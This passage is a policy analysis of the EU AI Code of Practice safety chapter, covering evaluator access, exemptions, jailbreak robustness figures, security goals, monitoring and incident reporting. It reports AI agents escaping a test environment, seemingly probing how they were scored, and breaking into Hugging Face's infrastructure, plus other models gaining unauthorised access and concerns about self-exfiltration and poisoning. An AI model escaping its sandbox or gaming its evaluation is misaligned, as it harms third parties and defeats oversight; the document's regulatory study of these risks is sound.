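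The signatory may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without their permission. This protects the tests as well as the evaluators, because a model trained on the questions may do well on them without having the wider ability. The signatory also may not take legal action against evaluators or cut off their accounts because of what they test or publish, provided the evaluators meet certain conditions. For example, they must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the signatory's disclosure procedure, but the signatory normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days.

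This protection matters because breaking a model's safeguards often violates a company's terms of use, and researchers who fear a lawsuit may not report what they find. But the access covers versions on the market, so Measure 3.5 gives evaluators no right to examine a more capable model that the company uses only internally.

Some evaluators want to work inside the companies for this reason. METR argues that nobody can use an ordinary pre-release test to verify whether models are merely learning to evade their monitors, because verifying this requires deep access to internal systems. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get access similar to an employee's over an extended period. The AI Office has asked for views on which logs and training data these outsiders should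 see, who should assess their qualifications, and when a company may redact their reports.

Closer access makes independence harder to keep, since evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may adopt the staff's view of the risks. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would bar embedded organisations from having other significant business with AI companies or accepting payment that depends on their findings. It also asks companies to embed several organisations and let them publish their disagreements. These conditions are more specific than the chapter's definition of independence, and the AI Office could adopt them as guidance.

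### Similarly safe or safer models

A provider does not have to involve outside evaluators if it shows under Appendix 2 that its model is no riskier than a safe reference model. It makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model might be exempt for biological weapons risk but not for cyber offence risk.

A model can become a reference if it has completed the full assessment and the AI Office has received its Model Report, or if it was on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. In both cases, the provider must know enough about the model, which the chapter assumes for the provider's own models, and must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

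The older models never had to pass the assessment that the chapter requires for new ones. One argument for accepting them is that a year or more of use by millions of people can reveal problems that a few weeks of testing would miss. This argument holds for risks that show up in everyday use. The absence of biological attacks is much weaker evidence of safety, because few people would attempt one and a failed attempt might never become known. The rule also matters less each year for the most advanced models, which are well ahead of those from mid-2025, but it remains useful to providers of smaller and cheaper models.

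The new model must then meet three conditions. The provider must not foresee the new model causing harm in a materially different way from the reference model. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that add no material risk. And the provider must not know of any difference between the models, for instance in architecture or safeguards, that could materially raise the risk.

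Comparing two models is easier than measuring the danger of one, because if a benchmark exaggerates biological skill by the same amount for both, the error cancels out. But a short benchmark can miss a large difference. Suppose two models each answer 200 questions, with a true success rate of 60% and independent errors. Chance alone will often put their scores several points apart, and the 95% range for the difference is about 10 points either way. To narrow that to 2 points, the provider would need to ask each model about 4,600 questions. Using the same questions for both models also narrows the range if they tend to fail on the same ones. Appendix 2.2 requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for such measurement errors.

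Adding more questions won't help if the benchmark is too easy, because two models that both score 97% may differ greatly on harder problems. Errors in comparing two models also don't cancel out when elicitation works better for one than for the other, or when only the newer one recognises the test. Most benchmarks measure capabilities, but the risk of losing control also depends on what a model tends to do.

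Lightweight benchmarks are therefore good enough for models closely related to the reference model, such as a smaller one that the provider trained on the same data with the same methods. For a model with a new architecture or training method, the comparison depends almost entirely on the third condition, under which the provider reports the differences it knows about. The exemption also removes the outside evaluators who might have noticed if the provider's judgement was wrong.

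This could get worse if each exempted model served as the reference for the next, because five successive gains of 2 points, each minor by itself, would add up to 10. Appendix 2 seems to prevent this for new models, since a new reference model must have completed the full assessment and the exempted tests count as missing parts of it. But the appendix doesn't expressly forbid such a chain.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example after an incident that shows that its risks are unacceptable. The provider of a model that relied on it then has six months to find another reference model or run the tests it had skipped. Appendix 2 does not require the provider to take the dependent model off the market in the meantime.

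## Required safeguards and security measures

A provider can release a model with dangerous capabilities if its safeguards make the risk acceptable. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, which limit what the model does and what people can get it to do. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model against theft and unauthorised access, including attempts by the model to copy itself out of the provider's systems. The safety mitigations depend on security because anyone who steals the model's parameters can run it without the provider's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

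### Safety mitigations

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate", which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The pressure may come from jailbreaking (getting a model to answer requests it should refuse) or from fine-tuning attacks, in which someone retrains the model to remove its safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give eight kinds of example:

- filtering and cleaning the training data
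- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out
- training the model to refuse certain requests or answer them unhelpfully
- staging access, for instance by starting with vetted users
- offering tools that other companies can use to reduce the risk
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour with high assurance
- techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as ways to identify models or monitor incidents
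- emerging methods, such as ways to stop a model from subverting its other safeguards

None of these is compulsory, and each has limits. For example, Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Developers also can't easily be sure they have removed all the harmful material from a large dataset. They may not want to remove some risky abilities at all, because customers pay for the same coding skill that helps an attacker.

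The right safeguards also depend on how the provider releases the model, which Measure 5.1 requires it to consider. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can filter every request and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get past the filters. If it publishes the parameters, users can run the model without those filters, leaving only the safeguards built into the model. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed "unlearning", a set of techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. Some evidence suggests that filtering such knowledge out of the data before training lasts better. A provider that wants to publish a highly capable model may therefore struggle to claim robustness against fine-tuning attacks unless it can show that the model never acquired the dangerous ability.

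Measure 5.1 doesn't define "sufficiently" robust. Under Commitment 5, the safeguards have to make the risk acceptable, so how robust they must be depends on the risk acceptance criteria that the provider wrote for itself. Replacing those criteria with one number for all providers would be difficult. A filter that stops 99% of a list of known attacks may stop far fewer new ones, so regulators would have to choose the attacks as well as the percentage, and keep updating both.

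Developers increasingly combine safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. Suppose a harmful request has to get past the model's refusal training, an output filter and account monitoring, each of which misses 20% of such requests. If the safeguards fail independently, 0.8% (0.2³) of the requests get past all three, but if the same disguise works against all of them, 20% do. A provider that multiplies failure rates therefore needs evidence that its safeguards fail for different reasons.

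### Testing the safeguards

Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test their safety mitigations, including under attack, with techniques that are at least state of the art. The breadth and depth of the tests must match how much the decision to proceed depends on the mitigations. For example, if a provider has good evidence that its model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, it needs little evidence about its filter for biology questions. If it concedes that the model could help and relies on the filter to prevent this, it has to test the filter thoroughly.

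The provider must consider whether its mitigations work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented or disabled them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. A provider can count the attacks that its filter stopped last month, but to assess the last factor it has to guess how many people will try to get around the filter next year and what methods they will use.

How robust a safeguard appears depends heavily on how many attempts attackers make. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection attacks, which use specially designed inputs to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. The figures came from AI developers and covered major models released up to July 2025. If attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, a 50% chance over ten attempts means about a 7% chance on each. The same safeguard would then stop about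 93% of single attempts but fail against about 97% of attackers who made 50 attempts. Providers that report only the single-attempt figure make their safeguards look much stronger than they are against a persistent attacker. They can reduce the danger by limiting how often a suspicious user may try.

The UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak (a technique that works across a range of harmful requests) in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But the effort required has grown for some models. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. That is progress, but a few hours of expert work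 won't deter a well-funded group.

By the summer of 2026, the best safeguards were stronger still. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated that the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks varied more than a hundredfold. The testers jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

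*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) obtained 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, one of the models that held up in FAR.AI's tests. At least four of five judges agreed that each answer was harmful. The attacker was an AI model that ran for days with no human expert involved. The two sets of results are compatible, because FAR.AI looked for a reliable way to get help with a few very dangerous activities, while the red-team study counted individual failures across many kinds of harm. The chapter doesn't specify which of these a provider should measure. For biological weapons, a reliable method matters more than a single answer, since an attacker needs correct help at many steps. But if a single answer could cause serious harm, the provider has to count individual failures too.

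The red-team study also shows why Appendix 3.3 covers future changes. Its attacker obtained 1,315 harmful answers from the older Opus 4.8 and fewer than half as many from Fable 5. It then obtained 1,282 from Fable 5.1, even though the researchers used only half as many families of attack on that model. On the attacks common to all three models, most of Fable 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 disappeared with this minor update. The counts don't show how often attacks succeeded, because that also depends on the number of attempts, but they are good evidence against assuming that a new version is at least as robust as the last one. A provider that relied on its Fable 5 results to justify the safeguards on Fable 5.1 would have been badly wrong.

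Comparing how much it costs to jailbreak different providers' models could help the AI Office decide which safeguards are "appropriate", since there is no fixed standard. If two providers can make a jailbreak cost more than $14,000, a third whose model can be jailbroken for about $140 would struggle to argue that its safeguards are state of the art.

### The Security Goal

Commitment 6 requires each provider to define a Security Goal that specifies which threat actors its security should withstand, given its models' current and expected capabilities. The goal must cover at least two groups. Samwald and colleagues define the first, "non-state external threats", as operations roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.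 The second group is insiders, such as disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the company, and AI models that try to copy themselves to outside systems.

This is much more specific than anything in Commitment 5, where no measure describes the people who might try to jailbreak the model. FAR.AI's $14,000 is less than a fiftieth of the budget a provider must assume a thief has. Someone who wants to misuse a model may well have less money than someone who wants to steal it, but a group with €1 million could spend it on either.

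The Security Goal must also include "other expected threat actors", which could include foreign intelligence services, although they aren't named in any measure. A provider that expects a state to try to steal its model has to plan for this, but one that doesn't expect it, or claims not to, can set a lower goal. In its Model Report, the provider must justify its claim to have met the goal, including how far its measures align with standards or guidance such as a RAND report on securing model weights, which describes five security levels and gives a benchmark for each. The chapter doesn't require a particular level, although an earlier example of a Framework by METR set RAND's third level as the minimum. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that OpenAI's framework did not tie its security controls to the RAND levels.

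### Listed measures and equivalents

Appendix 4 lists the security measures a provider must take to meet its goal. Each has an objective and a listed method for achieving it. A provider may use a different method, for instance because its computer systems work differently, but the substitute must achieve the same objective, and the provider must justify it in the Model Report. The table gives examples, and its last column suggests what a reviewer could check, which the appendix does not specify.

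| Objective | Listed measure | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent copying of parameters to unmanaged devices | Access controls, with alerts if someone makes such a copy | Make a harmless test copy and see whether it sets off an alert |
| Prevent access to parameters in storage or transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security, with the keys on a dedicated security chip | Inspect the encryption settings and where the keys are |
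| Prevent unnecessary access through software interfaces | Explicit authorisation and multi-factor login, reviewed at least every six months | Compare the access list with current staff and their tasks |
| Reduce the risk that a model copies itself out | Sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems | Run a test program inside and see what it can reach |
| Reduce the risk of sabotage | Checks of the training data for tampering | Plant altered samples and see whether the checks find them |

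Another listed measure is to harden the interfaces through which people and programs reach the parameters, for instance by limiting how much data can leave. If the parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes, a thief could copy them in under 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would extend this to 100 days and give the security team far more time to notice. But the attackers described in the glossary have several months, so the limit only works if someone also watches for slow copying. Appendix 4.5 requires monitoring tools on all networks and devices, and a team that responds to their alerts.

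Some of the listed measures are qualified. Providers must obtain regular outside security reviews only if their "internal expertise is inadequate", and they make that judgement first themselves. They must red-team their own networks "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks".

### Security controls and open-ended claims

A reviewer can confirm most of the controls in the table in an afternoon, and the findings will probably still hold a week later. Resistance to jailbreaks is harder to confirm because the reviewer would have to consider everything a user might type, and a single new technique can overturn a year of good results. Thieves also have to get into the company's systems first, whereas every paying customer can legitimately experiment with the model.

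The difference is smaller than it looks, though, because a claim to meet the Security Goal is also open-ended. A company can have every listed control in place and still lose its model through one stolen account or an unknown software flaw. The inspection shows that the controls exist, but whether they would keep out ten professionals for several months is a prediction, which the provider can test only by having people attack its systems. The checklist is still valuable because many thefts would presumably exploit basic omissions, such as an old account that nobody closed.

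If someone finds a jailbreak for a model on the provider's servers, the provider can often block it and limit further harm, but it can't get stolen parameters back. This is a good reason for the chapter to be more specific about security than about safeguards. Blocking a jailbreak afterward doesn't help, though, if the first successful one leads to a catastrophe before anyone notices.

### How the duties depend on capability

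Commitments 5 and 6 impose standing duties, but the mitigations a provider needs increase as its models reach higher tiers, and it may phase in security as capabilities grow. Phasing makes sense early in development, when a thief would gain little from a half-trained, barely capable model. It becomes risky if the model reaches the next tier earlier than the provider forecast, because a thief could then steal it while it has only the protection meant for the lower tier. Measure 6.1 reduces this risk by requiring the Security Goal to reflect expected as well as current capabilities, so a careful provider would strengthen security early enough to allow for forecast error. A thief can also fine-tune a stolen model, which is another reason to protect it before it reaches the dangerous level.

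### The exemption for models weaker than an open one

The exemption in Commitment 6 depends most strongly on capability. A model is exempt from the whole commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

The argument for this exemption is that a criminal who can legally download a better model gains little by stealing a worse one, so the provider would be spending money to prevent a theft that hardly matters. The exemption most helps companies behind the frontier, which are often least able to afford a large security team. It also depends on better models being openly available, which regulators cannot easily reverse. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that EU rules apply to providers outside the Union, but that downloadable files can still cross its borders. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*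 (2025) argues that open release makes many standard security mitigations ineffective because the developer loses control of the model.

How often the exemption applies depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, citing outside data, put the gap at four to eight months, and CEPS put it at about six. If a provider releases a closed model in January and a better open one appears in July, the provider no longer has to protect the January model under Commitment 6, even if millions of people still use it. A leading company would probably keep its defences anyway, because it needs them for the successor it is training on the same machines, but a slower company might drop them.

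The chapter does not define "inferior". A model that is worse than another at mathematics and coding may be better at virology, so a provider that could rely on an average score might fail to protect the ability that makes its model dangerous. The purpose of the commitment supports a stricter reading, under which the model must be inferior in every capability that matters for a systemic risk. In the glossary, comparisons between models refer to single versions. A provider therefore shouldn't use a comparison between an open model and its public version, which refuses questions about viruses, to justify leaving its unrestricted version unprotected.

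The provider also makes the comparison itself. Weak elicitation makes its model look less capable, which makes the model more likely to qualify. A provider that calls its model "similarly safe or safer" must justify this in the Model Report, but Measure 7.3 does not require such a justification for this exemption.

A more serious objection is that Commitment 6 addresses more than theft. The security measures in Appendix 4 also protect training against sabotage. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data can make a model behave in undesired ways when it receives specific prompts. If someone did this to a model that many European companies use, a better open model would not protect those companies. Even if stealing a model would be pointless, that is no reason to exempt its provider from checking its training data or controlling who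 can alter the model.

The exemption is therefore reasonable for measures that only prevent copying, but too broad for those that prevent tampering. The AI Office could correct this by issuing guidance on what "inferior" means and which protections a widely used model needs regardless. Article 55 provides a legal basis for this guidance because it requires adequate cybersecurity for every model in the systemic-risk class, with no exception for models that a downloadable model has surpassed in capability.

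## Documentation, responsibilities and incident reports over a model's life

After a provider tests a model and its safeguards, it may retrain the model or connect it to new tools, customers may use it in unexpected ways, and attackers may find how to bypass a filter. The chapter's remaining duties therefore continue after release: monitoring, updated reports, clear responsibilities (Commitment 8), incident reports (Commitment 9) and record-keeping (Commitment 10).

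### Deadlines from notification to the last record

Suppose a provider notifies the Commission on 3 May 2027 that it is planning a model in the systemic-risk class, and releases the model on 4 October. Samwald and colleagues set these deadlines:

| Duty | Deadline | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the Framework | Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | 31 May 2027 |
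| Give the AI Office the unredacted Framework | Within five business days of confirming it or any update | 7 June 2027 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions | 4 or 25 October 2027 |
| Send an updated Model Report | Within five business days of confirming the update | Depends on the update |
| Update the report on one of the provider's most capable models | At least every six months | 4 April 2028 |
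| Reassess the Framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | 4 October 2028 |
| Keep incident records | At least five years from the incident or the record, whichever is later | Depends on the incident |
| Keep the model's technical documentation | At least 10 years after release | 4 October 2037 |

A Framework counts as confirmed once it has the approvals that the provider's own rules require. The provider must confirm it by the earlier of the two deadlines, which in the example is 31 May, four months before release. If the provider wanted to release the model on 24 May instead, it would have to confirm the Framework by 10 May.

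The early date is useful because the provider has no finished model to test in May, so it must write its tiers before it knows how the model will score. It can change them later, but the AI Office would see from the changelog that it did so after the results came in.

The provider runs the lighter tests during training. Their trigger points may depend on training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, how much computing power it uses to answer, or which tools it can use. A provider that tests only when training compute doubles would not test the model when first connecting it to the internet, even though that connection may change what the model can do more than another month of training would.

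The provider completes the full assessment before release and must submit the Model Report by release day. The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so it may not read the provider's case for releasing the model until customers are already using it. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must then send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the wider risk picture. The AI Office could therefore have those reasons for up to three weeks before it receives most of the test results.

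After release, the provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined. If the cause is a change the provider plans to make to the model, such as adding a web browser, it must complete a new full assessment and update the report before offering the change to customers. For other causes, such as the invention of a better test, the only deadline is "a reasonable amount of time".

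The six-month rule backs up the general duty to update, and it has exceptions. The provider can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will follow in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. An unchanged model can still become more dangerous as attackers learn to use it better. The general duty to update covers that case only if the provider notices the increased danger.

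In the yearly Framework assessment, the provider checks whether its procedures still suit its models and whether it has followed them. It must record any breaches of its own Framework, with the reasons, and make a plan if further breaches are possible. Measure 1.4 requires providers to give the AI Office the Framework and its updates but does not mention this assessment. The assessment, including any record of breaches, may therefore stay inside the company unless the AI Office asks for it.

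### What a Model Report contains

Part of the Model Report describes the model's architecture, its training method and data, the versions on sale, and how people have used the model so far, including any use in building or overseeing other models. The provider also specifies how it intends the model to behave. This includes the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything) and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions.

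The rest is the provider's argument for going ahead and the evidence for it. Measure 7.2 requires the provider to justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, and to list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. In the earlier hospital example, the provider assumed that 10% of criminal groups would get past its safeguards. It could write that its justification fails if monitoring puts that share above 20%, or if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on most harmful requests. If either happens, the provider has to update the report.

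This is one of the chapter's better provisions, because the provider commits itself before it has a reason to explain away bad news. But unlike the tiers, these conditions don't have to be measurable. A provider could write that its justification fails after "a significant change in the threat landscape", and nobody could show that such a change had occurred.

The evidence must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. For each evaluation, the provider describes the tasks, the scoring, the elicitation and, where possible, how the scores compare with those of people. It also provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and any trajectory that materially informed its view of a risk. The provider must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when the model's capabilities are fully elicited. If the difference is large,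 the case for release depends mainly on the safeguards.

The report also covers the limits of those safeguards, the provider's plans for developing the model over the next six months, and any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers.

### What a reader can check

A reader with the full report can rescore the samples, recalculate the statistics and compare the results with the tiers in the Framework. If the report describes a task in enough detail, the reader can also run the task on the public version of the model and see whether the score is similar.

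Five samples will reveal common faults but miss many rare ones. Suppose the scoring software wrongly marks some successful attempts as failures. If this happens in half of all attempts, the chance that at least one of five random samples shows the fault is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The chance falls to 41% if it happens in one attempt in ten, and to about 10% if it happens in one in fifty. A 95% chance of seeing the fault would require 29 samples in the one-in-ten case and 149 in the one-in-fifty case. The AI Office can obtain a sufficiently large number of further samples on request.

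The reader has to take the provider's word that the samples are random, that the evaluators tried as hard as the report claims, and that the version they tested matches the one on sale. The reader also can't see any test that the provider left out because it considered the result irrelevant. Leaving out a relevant result would break the rule, but the report would still look complete. The AI Office could reduce the need for trust by choosing the sample numbers itself, although the chapter does not provide for that.

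Reports from different companies are also hard to compare. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposed a common template, mainly so that regulators in other countries could reuse the results. It would state which version of the model the evaluators tested, what access they had, how they elicited its abilities, which statistical tests they applied and which hazards they covered. The template would also help the AI Office, because a blank field is easier to notice than a missing paragraph in a long report. Providers could still use different test methods.

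### Who is responsible inside the company

Someone has to make these judgements and be able to act on them. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that the AI Office will presume to be sufficient if it is appropriate for the provider's risks:

- Oversight means supervising how the company manages systemic risk. A board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body does this.
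- Ownership means managing the risks and the response to serious incidents. It falls to the executives whose work creates the risks, such as the head of research or the head of product, and they pass parts of it down to their managers.
- Support and monitoring means helping those executives and checking on them, including through risk assessments. An executive such as a chief risk officer does this and must not also run research or product development.
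- Assurance means telling the board or other oversight body whether the arrangement works. This is a task for someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

Suppose the head of product wants to release a model next week, and a late test shows that its biology filter is weak. The head of product owns the risk and has to manage it. The chief risk officer, who is not responsible for the launch, assesses how serious the weakness is. The board committee supervises the process, and the auditors later check whether everyone followed it. Measure 8.1 does not give the chief risk officer a veto. If the two executives disagree, the outcome depends on how the provider makes decisions, which it has to describe in the Model Report.

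The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which the EU Publications Office published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8 and concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it treats as the measure most in need of clarification. It considers the measures' wording, context and purpose, along with EU principles such as proportionality, and notes how the measures reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. It recommends priorities for each measure and provides a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

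A checklist suits this measure because a reviewer can easily find out whether a company has a risk committee and whether its chief risk officer also runs a research team. The other two measures are harder to check. Measure 8.2 requires that the people responsible receive appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A reviewer can look up the amounts but still has to judge whether they are enough. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture. Samwald and colleagues suggest several signs, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, internal reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. Surveys and complaints are more likely than an organisation chart to reveal that a company ignores its risk officer.

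### What the public can see

The public receives much less information than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a provider publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A Model Report summary needs only high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safety and security measures. The provider does not have to publish a Model Report summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

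Some secrecy is sensible, since a detailed account of which requests got past a filter would help the next attacker. The condition that publication be necessary is harder to defend, because the provider applies it first and can argue that the AI Office already has the full report. The opposing argument is that outside researchers often find faults that a company and its supervisor miss, so publication usually helps to assess the risk. This seems the better reading for a frontier model, because few people in any one office know all four specified risks well. The AI Office would have to adopt this reading before providers could rely on it or critics could enforce it.

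Measure 10.1 requires the provider to keep further records and hand them over on request. These include detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safeguards, which the provider must keep for at least 10 years. The provider must also keep track of its key decisions and its reasons for choosing particular methods. The measure sets the 10-year period before it mentions this second group of records, so it is unclear whether the period applies to them. They would matter most in an investigation, since they show what the provider knew when it decided to proceed.

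### Monitoring a model in use

Measure 3.5 requires the provider to monitor a model from release until retiring it from the market, to find out whether the risks might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Samwald and colleagues' examples of monitoring methods include user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, rewards for people who find flaws, and logging that protects users' privacy. A provider that sells its own products built on the model, such as a chatbot, must also monitor the model in those products. The provider must also give some outside evaluators access to the model.

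CADE reported on a July 2026 presentation by the AI Office about usage data. Such data can replace some of the guesses in a risk estimate. In the hospital example, the provider assumed that 40 criminal groups a year would try to misuse the model. If the provider finds 40 such groups in its logs for the first three months, the yearly figure is closer to 160. With the other assumptions unchanged, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.2 to 0.8 a year. The provider would then have strong reason to reconsider whether the risk is acceptable.

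Finding those groups is difficult because harmful use is rare. Suppose 1 in 100,000 conversations is part of an attack, and an automatic monitor catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. In 10 million conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts is genuine. A reviewer who checks 200 alerts a day would need about 50 working days to check them all. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters makes a related point about monitors that read a model's chain of thought. An analyst may be able to recognise bad behaviour in a single record, but that does not mean the monitor will work as an alarm across millions of records.

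A provider that publishes its model's parameters can't see what people do with their own copies, so it has to look for signs of use elsewhere, such as in known malware or on public forums. The monitoring duty does not cover models that a provider uses only internally.

### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities. The deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

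| Consequence | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The initial report includes the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model and its role, and the provider's response. The provider then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of that. By then it must have analysed the root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident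 and any safeguards that failed. The deadlines allow for exceptional circumstances, and a provider that lacks some information can say so in its report.

Providers have longer to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, although death is the graver harm. This may be because a breach can still be spreading, so a few days' warning can protect other companies, while the link between a chatbot and a death may take time to establish.

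The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It does not mention cybersecurity breaches. Because the chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over other interpretations, a provider could argue that it need not report a break-in unless the break-in also led to one of these harms. That argument would largely defeat the main purpose of the five-day deadline, which seems to be to get breaches reported before anyone has worked out the damage. A signatory that follows the chapter as written should report serious breaches anyway.

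There is little official guidance on the reporting threshold. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incidents with high-risk AI systems expressly left out the reporting duty in Article 55. In November 2025, the Commission published a separate reporting template for systemic-risk models, which helps a provider that has decided to report. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Christoph found in February 2026 that the criteria for a serious incident remained partly unspecified.

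An incident should also lead to new assessments. Serious incidents and near misses (incidents that could have happened but did not) are grounds for updating a Model Report, even if they involved a similar model from another company. Providers can therefore learn from each other's safety failures, but only if they hear about them. Christoph points out that aviation regulators use incident databases to revise their tests and that AI has no comparable industry-wide system.

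### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. In its August 2026 investigation, METR counted about 700 agents that took part in the attack and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

The five-day category fits best because it expressly includes cyberattacks. The two-day category requires a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and part of a model-hosting platform is unlikely to qualify as critical infrastructure. The 15-day category could also apply if the agents seriously damaged property or exposed personal data in breach of data protection law. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats the incident as reportable under the Act but warns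 that future ones may not be.

OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. The initial report was due by 25 July if OpenAI first became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, or by 21 July if staff had already connected its models to the attack when Hugging Face disclosed it.

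A company that monitors its models badly learns of an incident later and so gets more time to report it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report acknowledges that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Those signs concerned earlier events, so they did not start the five-day period for the Hugging Face breach. But near misses like those events should lead a signatory to assess its models again. They also show why Commitment 8 matters, since warnings are of little use unless someone is responsible for reading them and has the authority to stop the test.

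### Whether the rules reach an unreleased model

The Act's reporting rules may not apply to the incident, because the test took place inside OpenAI. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that two models were involved. OpenAI described the main one as an internal research model that it had never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. In The Next Web's view, the duties in Article 55 begin only when a provider places a model on the market. Küsters also thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) of the Act exempts testing before release.

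A Commission official took a different view in a statement reproduced in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading fits the Act's purpose. The exemption leaves companies free to experiment, but an attack on another company's servers is more than an experiment, and the victim suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale. However, the exemption refers to activity before release, and a model that escapes has not been placed on the market in any ordinary sense, so a court might reject the Commission's reading.

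The chapter's wording is broader. Signatories, including OpenAI, commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the recitals extend to development before release. But the Code is only a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. If Article 55 doesn't apply to an unreleased model, the AI Office could criticise a signatory for breaking its commitment but would find it hard to fine the company. Even so, if OpenAI's second model was already on the market, its involvement alone could trigger the duty to report.

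Even on the Commission's reading, the protection comes late. If the rules apply only once a model escapes, the provider has no legal duty to secure the test beforehand, and the AI Office has no right to be told about an attempted escape that the provider stopped at the last moment.

### What the AI Office has received

Herbosch writes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office. Neither the report nor its date is public, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the five-day deadline. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported in October that the AI Office had considered documents provided voluntarily by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and had sent formal requests for information. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

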